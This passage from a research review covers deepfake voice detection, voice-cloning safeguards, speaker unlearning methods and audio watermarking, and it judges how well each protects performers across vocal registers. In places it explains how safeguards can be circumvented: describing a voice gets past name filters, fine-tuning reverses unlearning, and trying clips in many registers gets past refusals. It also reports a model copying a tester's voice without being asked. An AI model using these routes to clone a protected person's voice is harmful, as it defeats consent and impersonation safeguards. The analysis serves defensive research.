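The detector may learn any difference between the real and synthetic clips, even one unrelated to synthesis. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5* that some earlier databases in the ASVspoof series of detection challenges contained such shortcuts. For the latest database, they made real and synthetic clips more alike in peak loudness, total length and the silence at each end. Speaking style could become a shortcut too. If all the real speech in training is calm, a detector might learn to treat shouting as a sign of synthesis.

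The challenge results appear in a second paper, also called *ASVspoof 5*, in which Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) score each detector by its cost:

cost = 1.9 × *R* + *M*

*R* is the share of real clips that the detector flags as fake, and *M* is the share of fakes that it misses. A detector that flags 2% of real clips and misses 8% of fakes has a cost of 0.118. If the two rates were swapped, the cost would be 0.172.

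The main ranking used the best possible threshold for each system, which the organisers could find only because they knew which clips were real. A platform has to fix its threshold in advance, and the top system among those using pre-trained speech models did badly when tested with a preset threshold. A clip counted as real if its score, meant to be the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, was above −ln 1.9, or about −0.64. This system's scores were instead between 0 and 1, apparently probabilities, so every clip counted as real. Converting each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) largely fixed the problem. For example, a clip rated 0.3 then scores −0.85 and counts as fake.

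### ASVspoof 5, circulating fakes and songs

The speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from LibriVox, where volunteers record audiobooks, often at home. The detection test covers 737 speakers, with about 139,000 real clips and 542,000 synthetic ones from 16 attack methods that do not appear in the training set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that audiobook reading is a narrow sample. They break the results down by attack method and audio compression but not by speaking style, so any passages in which volunteers do character voices are grouped with plain narration.

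In a later test, four of the top five systems that could use pre-trained models had equal error rates of 3.3–4.3% on ASVspoof 5 clips and 6.9–14.7% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from social media and video sites. Training data seems to matter more than the speakers' fame. Every version of another detector whose training data included ASVspoof 5 had error rates of only 2.0–3.1% on In-the-Wild, but 21.7–25.9% on Codecfake, whose fakes come from neural codecs, networks that compress audio and rebuild it. Open-source detectors also did much worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of media that circulated online in 2024, than on older benchmarks.

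Neural codecs make it harder to say what counts as fake. Clips that had passed through one called Encodec were among the hardest in ASVspoof 5, because the codec can leave traces in real speech that resemble those left by a speech generator. Wang and colleagues note that software for cleaning up noisy recordings might leave similar traces. If a studio restored an actor's old tapes this way, a detector could flag a genuine performance as fake.

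Singing has separate benchmarks. SingFake, released in 2023, contains real and fake songs by 40 singers in five languages. It found that detectors trained on speech did much worse on songs, and that training on songs helped considerably. The controlled track of the 2024 SVDD challenge had 164 singers, and the best system reached an error rate of 1.65%. Both benchmarks contain only singing, so they cannot show whether a detector that works on a performer's interviews would wrongly flag her songs.

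### Detectors on emotional and acted speech

Two benchmarks from 2026 examine emotion directly:

| Benchmark | Speech in the test | Speakers | Results by style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | Audiobook reading | 737 | No |
| In-the-Wild | Public figures online | 58 | No |
| AffectDF | Acted sentences and podcasts | 8 | By emotion, and acted or spontaneous |
| EmoShift | Acted sentences, online monologues, conversations and podcasts | 10 in the matched recordings | By emotion and change of emotion |

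*AffectDF* (Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data had an equal error rate of 0.2% on that benchmark's test and 29.8% on AffectDF's. Five detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 had error rates of 12.5–35.3% on AffectDF.

Unfamiliar generators and recordings probably explain more of this weakness than emotion does. Mahapatra and colleagues attribute much of it to emotion, but their breakdown gives that explanation little support. Four of the five detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 made the most errors on neutral speech, and the fifth did almost as badly on neutral speech as on happy speech. The best of the five had error rates of 16.3% on neutral speech and 7.4% on surprised speech.

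The comparison between acted and spontaneous speech is also inconclusive. Four of the same five detectors did worse on acted speech after training on the 2019 data, but four did worse on spontaneous speech after training on ASVspoof 5, one of them only slightly. The test used the same three generators for both styles but different speakers, with only four in each group, so ordinary differences between voices could account for some of the results.

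In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) isolate emotion better. Both work at Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company. For their EmoShift benchmark, they joined pairs of recorded sentences from ten speakers. Both versions of each pair begin with the same recording and continue with the same second sentence, but one keeps the emotion of the first sentence and the other changes it. They also generated synthetic versions and ran seven detectors on all the audio.

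Five of the seven detectors rated synthetic speech as more genuine when its emotion changed. At a fixed threshold, the share of fakes that one of them missed rose by 6.8 percentage points, although its equal error rate hardly changed. On monologues from online videos, all seven missed more fakes when the emotion changed, by 9.7 to 25.3 points. The words also differed between the two groups of monologues, so these results are weaker evidence about emotion than those from the matched sentences.

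Averages can hide these effects. RawNet2, an older detector, rated synthetic speech as more fake when it ended in anger and less fake when it ended in sadness, but the changes cancelled almost exactly when averaged across all the emotions. Detectors also differ in which emotions cause the most errors. The best detector on AffectDF performed best on surprised speech, but a different detector in EmoShift had an error rate of 42% on surprised speech and 4% on sad speech.

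The results on real speech matter most to a performer whose own work might be flagged. In recorded conversations, the share of real clips flagged rose by 18.6 percentage points for one detector and 24.4 for another when the emotion changed. But both detectors were already worse than chance on these recordings, with equal error rates of about 59% and 62%, so a platform could not sensibly have used them there anyway. Two other detectors, built on a larger speech model, rated real speech as more genuine when its emotion changed.

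All seven detectors were trained on the 2019 data, which consists of sentences read in a studio. The results show that detectors trained on calm reading can behave unpredictably on expressive speech, but this may not be true of detectors trained on other kinds of speech. Neither benchmark reports separate results for whispering, singing or character voices.

### Comparing a clip with the person's own recordings

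A person-specific detector uses genuine recordings of the person who is supposed to be speaking. The detector in *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) compares a suspect clip with these recordings and calls the clip fake if the similarity score is below a threshold. It trains only on real speech, so it does not need examples from each new generator.

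One study compared each test clip with either an average of the person's reference recordings or the single closest recording. On the In-the-Wild dataset, its best model had an equal error rate of 25% with the average and 15% with the closest match, while three conventional detectors had rates of 33–53%. Averaging did slightly better on studio speech. The closest-match method also kept improving with more reference recordings, whereas averaging levelled off at about 20 recordings. This fits the idea that public figures' recordings vary too much for one template. However, the references for each In-the-Wild clip were all of the person's other real clips, which may have included parts of the same speech. A performance in a new role would have no such close match.

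Newer methods compare individual speech sounds. In *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025) divide the reference recordings into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and compare each phoneme in the suspect clip with the person's usual version. The method was about as accurate as earlier person-specific methods, but it also lets an examiner see which sounds seem wrong.

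*Profiling the Voice* (2026) presents a system that builds a statistical model of each phoneme and relies most on the 12 that the person pronounces most consistently. It needs little speech, roughly four minutes per person on average in a new dataset of ten Chinese public figures. Its equal error rate was 11.4% on that dataset and 7.2% on a set of English-speaking public figures. The best conventional detectors had rates of about 40%. The same underlying speech model without personal profiles is a fairer comparison, and its rates were 21.1% and 14.0%, so adding the profiles roughly halved the errors.

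### Why a genuine performance may look fake

A blocklist can use a high similarity score as a sign that a clip copies the performer, while a person-specific detector can use a low value of the same score as a sign that the clip is fake. The detector can therefore wrongly flag a genuine recording if the performer uses a vocal register missing from the enrolled recordings.

In the earlier invented example, the voice actor's interview template is (1, 0, 0), the character voice is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the threshold is 0.75. The actor's real performance of the character scores 0.60 against the interview template, so the detector classifies it as fake. A clone of the interview voice with an embedding of (0.9, 0.3, 0.32) scores 0.90, so the detector classifies it as genuine. Adding a template for the character would make the detector accept the real performance, but also a good clone of the character.

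The experiment with ten voice actors described earlier suggests that a detector with references in only one character style, set at its equal-error threshold, would label about a quarter of the actors' genuine recordings in another style as fake. It would also miss many modern clones, since the best verification models in VIPBench accepted nearly all of them.

Phoneme profiles might have the same difficulty. They give the most weight to the sounds that an actor pronounces most consistently in interviews, but those may be the sounds she changes for an accent. An American who always pronounces the *r* in "car" would drop it for many English accents.

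The Chinese dataset cannot show how often a performer's genuine but unusual speech causes false alarms. It excludes clips whose speaker embeddings were far from the person's usual profile. This filter removed interviewers and background speakers, but it may also have removed the person's own shouting and impressions. The remaining genuine clips are probably the ones least likely to cause false alarms, so the published error rates may be too low for performers.

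### Searching platforms for a likeness

A platform can search for a person without deciding whether each clip is fake. In October 2025 YouTube began opening a likeness-detection tool to creators in its partner programme. Creators enrol with identity documents and a short video of their face, and the tool lists uploads in which that face may appear. YouTube warned that the list could include creators' own genuine videos. The creator then decides which uploads to report, which is sensible because they usually know which performances are real and which uses they have authorised.

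At launch the tool searched for faces, which does little for a voice actor who never appears on screen. YouTube had announced a separate tool in 2024 to find AI-generated imitations of its partners' singing voices. As announced, that tool could help a singer find cloned songs, but not a clone of her speaking voice in an advertisement. A voice search wide enough to cover an actor's whole range would also return more sound-alikes for her to check.

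### A benchmark for performers

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) shows that detection datasets have grown mainly by adding new kinds of fakes and recording conditions. A benchmark for this problem should start with performers instead. Researchers could record 100 of them in the six registers proposed earlier for the listening study, from interview speech to whispering. Each would record on two days with the same equipment. The first day's recordings would serve as references and the second day's as test clips, so the software could not succeed merely by recognising the session.

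For every performer and register, the test would include five kinds of clips:

| Clip | Synthetic? | Performer's voice? | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The performer's genuine recording | No | Yes | A real performance flagged as fake |
| A clone made from the same register | Yes | Yes | An ordinary clone missed |
| A clone made from her interview | Yes | Yes | A clone missed because the register changed |
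| A sound-alike's genuine recording | No | No | A real person mistaken for her |
| A clone of the sound-alike | Yes | No | A lawful clone blocked |

Software should choose half of the sound-alikes and listeners the other half, since the two often disagree about which voices are similar. Some of the fakes should come from generators the detectors haven't encountered, because unfamiliar fakes cause many of their errors. The performers could also license some registers and not others. A cloning service would then have to allow the narrator voice and refuse the villain voice, which requires checking the licence as well as the audio.

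Developers would set one threshold using interview speech and keep it for every register. The benchmark would report the share of genuine clips flagged as clones and the share of clones missed in each register, because an overall rate can hide a high error rate in one of them. For example, if 95% of the genuine clips were interviews and 5% were character voices, a detector that flagged 2% of the interviews and 30% of the character voices would have an overall false-alarm rate of only 3.4%.

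Ten genuine test clips per performer would give 1,000 in each register. If the detector flagged 5% of them and the clips were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Clips from one performer resemble each other, however, which increases the uncertainty by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of clips per performer and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same performer's clips. With ten clips per performer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 1,000 clips give about as much precision as 526 independent ones, and the margin grows to 1.9 points. Recording 20 clips from each of 50 performers would give the same total but a margin of 2.3 points. Recruiting more performers therefore reduces the margin more than recording more clips of each.

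A platform could use benchmark results to decide how much evidence to require before removing a clip. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine interviews as cloned but 30% of genuine character voices, a flag on an interview would deserve far more weight than one on a character voice. Before removing a flagged character voice, the platform should ask for session records or check with the performer.

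## Can a model be made to refuse one person in every register?

A detector can only help after someone has made a clip. Developers also try to stop their models from producing a protected person's voice, either with checks around the model or by changing the model itself. Most tests of these measures use one register per person, usually audiobook reading. These tests don't show whether a model that refuses to copy an actress's narration would also refuse to copy her singing or her cartoon villain voice.

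### What deployed services refuse

The simplest check is to filter requests for names. This stops a user who asks for a performer by name, but an actor who has played fifty characters adds fifty more names to block, and other actors may have played some of the same characters. OpenAI's rules for voices made from descriptions cover fictional characters as well as real people, so a filter enforcing them would need the names of both. A user who describes the voice without naming anyone would still get past the filter.

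A blocked-voice list, such as the one ElevenLabs keeps, compares sounds instead. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) recommended one for any broad release of voice cloning, to catch voices "too similar to prominent figures". ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* says that its list blocks the voices of hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. The list is mainly meant to prevent misinformation, so it is unlikely to include a voice actor whom few people know by name. ElevenLabs has also mentioned work to extend the safeguard to other languages, which suggests that the first version did not cover all of them and that an actor who dubs films into two languages might have been protected in only one.

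With a list of this kind, a clip of the villain gets the same check whether the user labels it "villain" or "my uncle". But the clip will match only if the list includes a template that resembles the villain. A user who only describes a voice supplies no clip, so the service would have to compare the finished speech with the list.

OpenAI took a stricter approach with GPT-4o, its conversational model. Its earlier Voice Engine could copy a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) announced that GPT-4o would speak only in preset voices from hired actors. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company trained the model on examples in the preset voices, then added a classifier that checks the speech during generation and blocks it if the speaker does not match the chosen preset. Training alone was not enough,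 because the model occasionally copied a voice without being asked. In one test it shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice like the tester's.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice, and about 96% of its alarms in English were correct. Its task is easier than a blocklist's because it only has to recognise the one permitted voice. It would stop a clone of Anne Hathaway's singing voice as readily as a clone of her interview voice, without a template for either.

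The preset voices themselves are the weak point. OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, voices copied from the user and various human recordings, but does not mention testing a preset voice that imitates someone else's manner. A preset that took on a performer's accent and rhythm might pass, much as Ula Hedwig used her own voice to imitate Bette Midler. Sky was a preset voice, so a check of this kind would have approved everything Sky produced.

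OpenAI also told the model not to sing at all in its first limited release of the new voice mode, and added filters to block music. This was a copyright precaution, but it would also have protected every singer's singing voice, though users who wanted a song could not get one. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that newer voice models complied with the company's policies on voice cloning and impersonation even when testers turned off the outer safeguards. The card gives no failure rate and does not mention whether testers asked for accents, characters or songs.

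The measures respond to the same user in different ways:

| Measure | Performer's name | Character's name | Description only | Clip in a new register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Refuses | Refuses if the character is listed | Allows | Allows |
| Blocked-voice list that checks clips | Has no clip to check | Has no clip to check | Has no clip to check | Allows unless the clip resembles a template |
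| Preset voices only | Uses a preset | Uses a preset | Uses a preset | Uses a preset |

Preset voices suit an assistant, but a cloning service is meant to copy voices its developer has never heard. It has to copy almost everyone but refuse a few people.

### Teaching a model to answer in a random voice

Speaker unlearning tries to build those exceptions into the model. The developer chooses forget speakers, whom the model should no longer reproduce, and trains it to keep copying everyone else, the retained speakers. The method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), uses the original model as a teacher for an edited copy. They applied it to VoiceBox, a cloning model that learns by filling in missing stretches of speech. The training works as follows:

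1. The developer takes a forget speaker's recording *f* and its text *y*.
2. The original model θ receives only the text. With no clip to imitate, it produces a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from, so the voice changes each time.
3. The edited model θ′ receives both the recording and the text. Training pushes its output towards the random-voice version, so that θ′(*f*, *y*) ≈ θ(*y*).
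4. In other training examples, the edited model receives a retained speaker's recording and practises copying it as before.

The edited model uses a random voice because a user could reverse a predictable change. If the model always raised a forget speaker's pitch, for example, a user could lower it and recover the original voice.

Kim and colleagues chose ten forget speakers from a collection of about 7,000 audiobook readers. They compared TGU with retraining the model from scratch without those ten people's recordings, and with a method that simply pushes the model away from its original output for them:

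| Model | Similarity to forget speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word errors for forget speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without their recordings | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its original output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

On the same scale, real recordings of one person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of different people scored 0.09. TGU's output was therefore about as similar to the forget speakers as an unrelated person's voice might be. Listeners agreed: on a five-point scale, 25 people rated the original model's similarity to the forget speakers at 4.44 and TGU's at 1.28. Similarity scores alone can mislead, since the model in the table's third row mostly avoided the forget speakers' voices by producing unintelligible noise.

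Retraining without the recordings failed because VoiceBox is a zero-shot model, which means it can copy voices it was not trained on. The original model copied the "other speakers" in the table well, although they were not in its training data. Removing ten readers out of 7,000 leaves that ability intact. Even if a developer deleted every recording of an actress from the training data, a user with a three-second clip could still clone her voice.

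TGU can protect people who were never in the training data, although the developer needs recordings of them to do the unlearning. For one such speaker, TGU reduced similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

### How tightly the edited model draws the boundary

Kim and colleagues also tested retained speakers who happen to sound like a forget speaker, using clips that scored above 0.40 against at least one forget speaker's recording. The edited model copied these clips almost as well as the original did, with an average similarity of 0.622 compared with 0.637.

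This helps sound-alikes more than it helps performers with a wide range. The edited model seems to have learned a fairly tight boundary around each forget speaker's voice. If a stranger's clip that scores 0.40 against an actress's narration falls outside that boundary, a villain voice of her own that scored only 0.30 might too. The model may compare voices differently from the verification software, so the scores can't establish whether it would. But nothing in the training teaches the model that the narrator and the villain are the same person.

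A user who wants the performer's voice needs only one clip that gets through. Suppose the edited model refuses 90% of her clips. If the outcomes were independent, a user who tried ten clips would have a 65% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Clips in the same register would probably succeed or fail together, so the user would do better to try clips in ten different registers. A famous performer's published work includes plenty of these.

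Unlike a filter, an edit to the model remains in place when someone downloads the model. Kim and colleagues tested whether further training could reverse the edit. After training on 15 minutes of audio from each forget speaker, the model copied them again, at a similarity of 0.735, but lost much of its ability to copy anyone else. Training on one minute from each speaker didn't reverse the edit. Most film actors have far more than 15 minutes of publicly available speech, so the edit would slow down a determined user but probably not stop one.

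### Filters and edits with up to 100 speakers

*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) compared filters with edited models for one, 15 and 100 forget speakers. The tests used audiobook speech and StyleTTS2, another cloning model. The researchers measured how similar each output was to its reference clip, then calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen output for a retained speaker is more similar to its clip than one for a forget speaker. An AUC of 0.5 means the model treats both groups alike, and 1.0 means it copies every retained speaker better than any forget speaker.

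Their filter compared each reference clip with every recording of every forget speaker. If any comparison scored above 0.86, the default threshold for that verification model, the filter replaced the clip with someone else's. They also tested an imaginary perfect filter that always knew who was speaking. The edited models learned to turn a forget speaker's clip into the style of a random retained speaker:

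| Method | AUC, 1 forget speaker | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Filter at 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Model edited with a version of TGU | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Model edited with real voices as targets | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| The same, with a penalty for resembling forget speakers | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The real filter did no better than having no filter, because it replaced permitted voices too. Even with one forget speaker, the average similarity between retained speakers' clips and the resulting speech fell from 0.87 to 0.63. Forget speakers scored the same when the perfect filter replaced their clips, so the real filter must have replaced almost everyone's clips.

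The filter's design made this likely. It uses the maximum-score rule with a separate template for every recording, so each stranger has many chances to match, and unrelated voices already score about 0.63 with this verifier. A higher threshold would have spared more of the retained speakers. So the result is strong evidence against using a default threshold with many templates, but only weak evidence against filters in general. The perfect filter shows roughly what better identification could achieve. It falls short of 1.0 partly because a replacement voice can happen to resemble the original.

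The penalty in the last row works on the numbers that represent the speaker's style inside the model. If *z* is the edited model's output, *r* a retained speaker's style and *v* a forget speaker's, then

penalty = max(0, ‖*z* − *r*‖² − ‖*z* − *v*‖² + 0.3)

Suppose the output's squared distance is 0.5 to the retained speaker and 0.6 to the forget speaker, which gives a penalty of 0.2. If training changes these distances to 0.3 and 0.9, the penalty drops to zero.

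With one forget speaker, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.95, higher than the perfect filter's. Some of that gain came from worse speech. For clips of the forget speaker, word errors rose from 2.7% in the unedited model to 7.9%, and an automatic rating of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Garbled speech is an acceptable way to refuse a stranger's request, but it would be a poor result for an innocent user whom the model mistook for the performer.

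Longer lists are harder partly because pushing a voice away from one forget speaker can push it towards another. Lertpetchpun and colleagues measured how similar each output was to the closest of the *other* forget speakers. With 100 forget speakers, the average was 0.91 even for the edited model with the penalty. They treat this as a leak of protected identities. But the average was 0.94 for the perfect filter, which uses only retained speakers' clips as replacements, so much of the resemblance probably arises because someone in a list of 100 people will sound rather like almost any voice.

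A performer's registers could use up this capacity quickly. If the model represented eight of her voices as differently as the voices of eight people, protecting 13 such performers would be about as hard as protecting 100 speakers. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since her registers probably have something in common, but nobody has measured how much.

TGU also did much worse here than on VoiceBox. The measures differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but another replication also found a weaker effect. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) rebuilt TGU on a third model, F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity to ten forget speakers had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510. A developer who uses a model other than VoiceBox should therefore not expect Kim and colleagues' result. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also tested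 only one model, with one collection of recordings and one verifier, and did not ask listeners to judge the output.

### Suppressing a voice during generation

Lee and colleagues propose TruS, a method that needs no training. It changes the numbers, called activations, that pass between the layers of F5-TTS while the model generates speech. TruS first averages the activations for clips of 30 retained speakers to form a prototype *P*. When a protected person's clip arrives, it finds the direction in which the activations *X* for that clip differ from the prototype, and removes the part of *X* that lies in that direction:

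*S* = (*X* − *P*) / ‖*X* − *P*‖

*X*′ = *X* − 1.2 (*X* · *S*) *S*

For example, if *P* is (3, 1) and *X* is (3, 4), then *S* is (0, 1) and *X*′ is (3, −0.8). The first number stays the same because the person shares it with the prototype. The second falls from 4 to −0.8 because the factor of 1.2 subtracts 4.8. TruS makes this change only in the layers and at the steps where the person's activations are least similar to the prototype, to limit the damage to the words and delivery.

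TruS reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten people from the training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten others. It does not alter requests for retained speakers, so their output did not get worse. It is hard to judge whether 0.48 amounts to a different voice, because Lee and colleagues do not report how two unrelated people score with their verifier and did not test the output on listeners.

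The TruS study is the only one of these to include acted speech. It used ten speakers from CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors saying sentences with different emotions. TruS reduced similarity from 0.217 to 0.131 and hardly changed the emotion. But a starting score of 0.217 means that, according to the verifier, the unedited model's output barely resembled the actors, so there was little resemblance to remove. F5-TTS may have copied emotional speech badly, or the verifier may have failed to recognise good copies, as verifiers often do when the register changes. A listening test could have helped show which explanation was right.

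TruS also has to be told that a clip belongs to a protected person before it acts, and the experiments supplied that information. A real service would have to compare the clip with a list of protected people, so it would again have to recognise the performer in a new register. If it succeeded, it could just refuse the request. TruS might still be useful because it calculates the direction from the clip itself. Once the service had identified the villain's voice as the actress's, TruS could suppress that voice without an earlier recording of it.

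### Requests that arrive one at a time

Performers will not all ask for protection on the same day. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, tested what happens when a developer handles requests one after another and discards each person's recordings afterwards. They used VoiceBox and five audiobook readers with very different voices. With TGU, the second request largely undid the first:

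| After request | First forget speaker, TGU | First forget speaker, CORTIS | Retained speakers, TGU | Retained speakers, CORTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.624 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.185 | 0.563 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.603 | 0.172 | 0.582 | 0.557 |
| 4 | Not tested | 0.198 | Not tested | 0.562 |
| 5 | Not tested | 0.178 | Not tested | 0.527 |

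To interpret the scores, Kim, Kang and colleagues compared 200 pairs of real recordings. Apart from outliers, pairs from the same person scored at least 0.46 and pairs from different people at most 0.32. By this measure, the first speaker's voice had come back completely. During the second request, the model is trained to copy retained speakers but not to treat the first speaker differently, so its general cloning ability extends to that person again.

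CORTIS, their alternative, protects the earlier edits in two ways. It changes only the 30% of the model's parameters that matter most for forgetting the new speaker and least for earlier forget speakers and retained ones. It also stores the main directions in which earlier requests changed the parameters, and removes those directions from each new update δ:

δ′ = δ − *UU*ᵀδ

The columns of *U* are the stored directions. If an earlier request used the direction (1, 0) and the new update is (0.3, 0.4), CORTIS changes the update to (0, 0.4). Without this step, the first two speakers' scores rose to 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request.

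Similarity stayed below 0.20 for all five forget speakers, but the model became worse at copying the retained speakers, whose average similarity fell from 0.649 to 0.527. If it kept falling at the same average rate, it would reach 0.46 after about eight requests. The decline was uneven, so this is a rough estimate, but a list of several hundred performers would be far longer than any tested.

The rule about discarding recordings comes from privacy law, under which people can ask a company to erase their data. It makes less sense for performers. An actress who wants a developer to refuse clones of her voice may be happy to let it keep some recordings for that purpose, and a blocklist needs templates anyway. The developer could then rerun TGU on the whole list at each request, although the computing time would grow with the list. For three speakers, Kim, Kang and colleagues put this at 87.5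 hours on two processors, compared with 3.5 hours for CORTIS to process the third request.

Sequential requests are also a problem for a single performer, because each new role may bring a new register. If a developer edits a model to forget her interview voice, and two years later she sends recordings of a new villain, the second edit could undo the first. CORTIS might prevent that, but the speakers in its test were easy to tell apart. Two registers of one person may share many parameters, which could help the model forget them together or make the edits interfere with each other.

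### The same problem in image generators

Removing people and artists' styles from image generators runs into similar problems. In earlier methods, successive removals conflict with one another, and malicious attacks can weaken or undo them. *ROVER*, a method for removing several people's identities from a generative model, addresses both weaknesses.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* found that after only a few unlearning requests, image generators forgot things they were supposed to keep and produced worse pictures. It attributes this to the parameters drifting further from their original values with each request, and argues for limiting the drift. Kim, Kang and colleagues tried two such limits on VoiceBox. The model kept much of its ability to copy retained speakers, but after three requests, the similarity score for the first speaker it was supposed to forget had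 risen back to 0.638 with one limit and 0.553 with the other. Staying close to the original parameters makes it easier for a cloning model to regain its original abilities, including the ability to copy voices the developer wanted it to forget.

The difference probably comes from how users identify the person. A text-to-image model usually needs the name of the painter or actor, so a developer can try to break the link between the name and the pictures. A voice-cloning model gets a recording of the person, which contains most of the information it needs. Image tools that accept a reference photograph are closer to voice cloning in this respect.

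Changes of style are a problem for image models too. If a developer removes a painter's name, a user can describe the brushwork instead, and a model trained to avoid the late paintings may still imitate the early ones. But a painter's finished pictures don't change, while an actress can produce a new voice at any time.

### A test across registers

The studies of TGU, speaker poisoning and CORTIS all train and test on audiobook reading. Some readers may do character voices, but the studies do not separate these from plain narration. TruS adds acted emotion but doesn't test whether protecting a person in one register also protects them in another. A developer therefore cannot tell from the published results whether making a model forget Hathaway's interviews would stop it from copying her singing.

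Research on unlearning in music generators hasn't answered this question yet either. *No Encore* (2025) studied text-to-music models and defined what to forget as pairs of text descriptions and pieces of music. Under that definition, a model could forget every listed song by a singer and still produce her voice in a new song.

A direct test is now feasible because some models handle several registers. *UniVocal* (2026), for example, describes a model that can switch between speech and singing. Its developers attribute part of the emotional quality of its output to training on varied singing, so the model seems to share some of what it learns between the two. The test would examine whether it also shares what it learns about a person's identity.

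The researchers could use the 20 performers and six registers proposed earlier for the listening study. They would make ten of the performers forget speakers and keep the other ten as retained speakers. The test would have two parts:

- **One register forgotten.** The researchers edit the model with recordings from a single register, such as interviews, then give it clips from all six. They repeat this for each register.
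- **One register left out.** They edit the model with recordings from five registers and test it on the sixth. This is closest to what a developer faces when a performer takes a new role.

Together these require 12 edited models. Kim, Kang and colleagues report that one round of TGU took 29 hours to train. If each model took that long, all 12 would take about 350 hours, or two weeks, on two processors.

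Similarity scores mean different things in different registers, as the CREMA-D result illustrates, so the researchers should report how much of the resemblance each edit removes:

share removed = (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / (*s*₀ − *s*₂)

Here *s*₀ is the similarity between the clip and the unedited model's output, *s*₁ is the same for the edited model, and *s*₂ is the average similarity between two different performers in that register. For TGU on audiobook speech, the published averages give

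(0.708 − 0.169) / (0.708 − 0.09) ≈ 87%

For TruS on acted emotion, the answer depends on the average score for different actors, which nobody has reported. The share would be 40% if that average were 0 and 74% if it were 0.10.

The ten retained performers are there to catch a false success. A model trained to forget ten cartoon villains might stop producing villains altogether, and the forget speakers' results alone would look excellent. The model should still produce the retained performers' villains as well as it did before. The researchers should include a few sound-alikes among the retained performers for the same reason.

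Users can also change register after the model has accepted a clip. They could upload a calm interview and ask for a song, or upload the villain voice and ask for a weather report in an ordinary voice. The test should vary the output's register separately from the clip's, and compare each output with the performer's genuine recordings in the same register. Fans should also judge a sample of the outputs. For methods like TruS, the system should have to identify protected people's clips itself.

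Suppose that making a model forget a performer's interviews removed 85% of the resemblance to her in interviews, 70% in shouting and 15% in character voices. The developer could tell her that the edit covered her ordinary voice reasonably well, but that she would need to supply recordings of each character. The developer could also make the model forget five registers and test it on a sixth, a character voice left out of the edit. If the edit removed 80% of the resemblance in that voice, the developer would have some reason to expect protection for her next role too. If it removed only 20%, the developer should promise to refuse only the registers it has recordings of.

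## What audio watermarks can do when the person is hard to define

Unlike blocklists and unlearning, a generator watermark does not depend on recordings of the performer. The company that runs a speech model adds a hidden signal to everything the model produces, so nobody has to decide whether an imitation of Anne Hathaway's interview voice, her singing or a character she has yet to play counts as her.

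A performer can use a watermark to find out which company to contact, and that company may still have the reference clip and the customer's details. A watermark in the podcast where Paul Lehrman heard his apparent clone could have pointed him to Lovo immediately. Like a deepfake detector, though, a watermark cannot show whose voice a clip imitates or whether that person agreed.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

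AudioSeal is a watermark that several research groups have tested. Its developers, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, trained two neural networks together, one to make the mark and one to find it. Neither network generates speech. The process works as follows:

1. The first network takes finished speech *s* and produces a much quieter signal δ of the same length.
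2. The software adds the two together, so the marked speech is *s* + δ.
3. During training, the software damages the result. It replaces some stretches with the unmarked original, silence or other audio, and applies an edit such as filtering or added noise.
4. The second network, the detector, gives a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 16,000 points in a second of audio. Training pushes the values towards 1 where the mark is present and towards 0 elsewhere.
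5. To check a clip later, the detector averages these values. By default it reports a mark if the average is above 0.5.

Training also keeps the mark quiet. People tend not to notice a faint sound when a louder one occurs at the same time in the same frequency range, so the training penalises the mark wherever it is loud compared with the speech around it. Listeners rated the quality of marked speech at 77 on average, compared with 80 for the originals.

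Because the detector works point by point, it can find one synthetic second in a ten-second clip, which would help if someone replaced a few words of a real interview. Averaging the values across the clip can hide such a change. If four seconds of marked speech came before six seconds of silence, a perfect detector would average 0.4 and report no mark. A platform should look at the individual values too.

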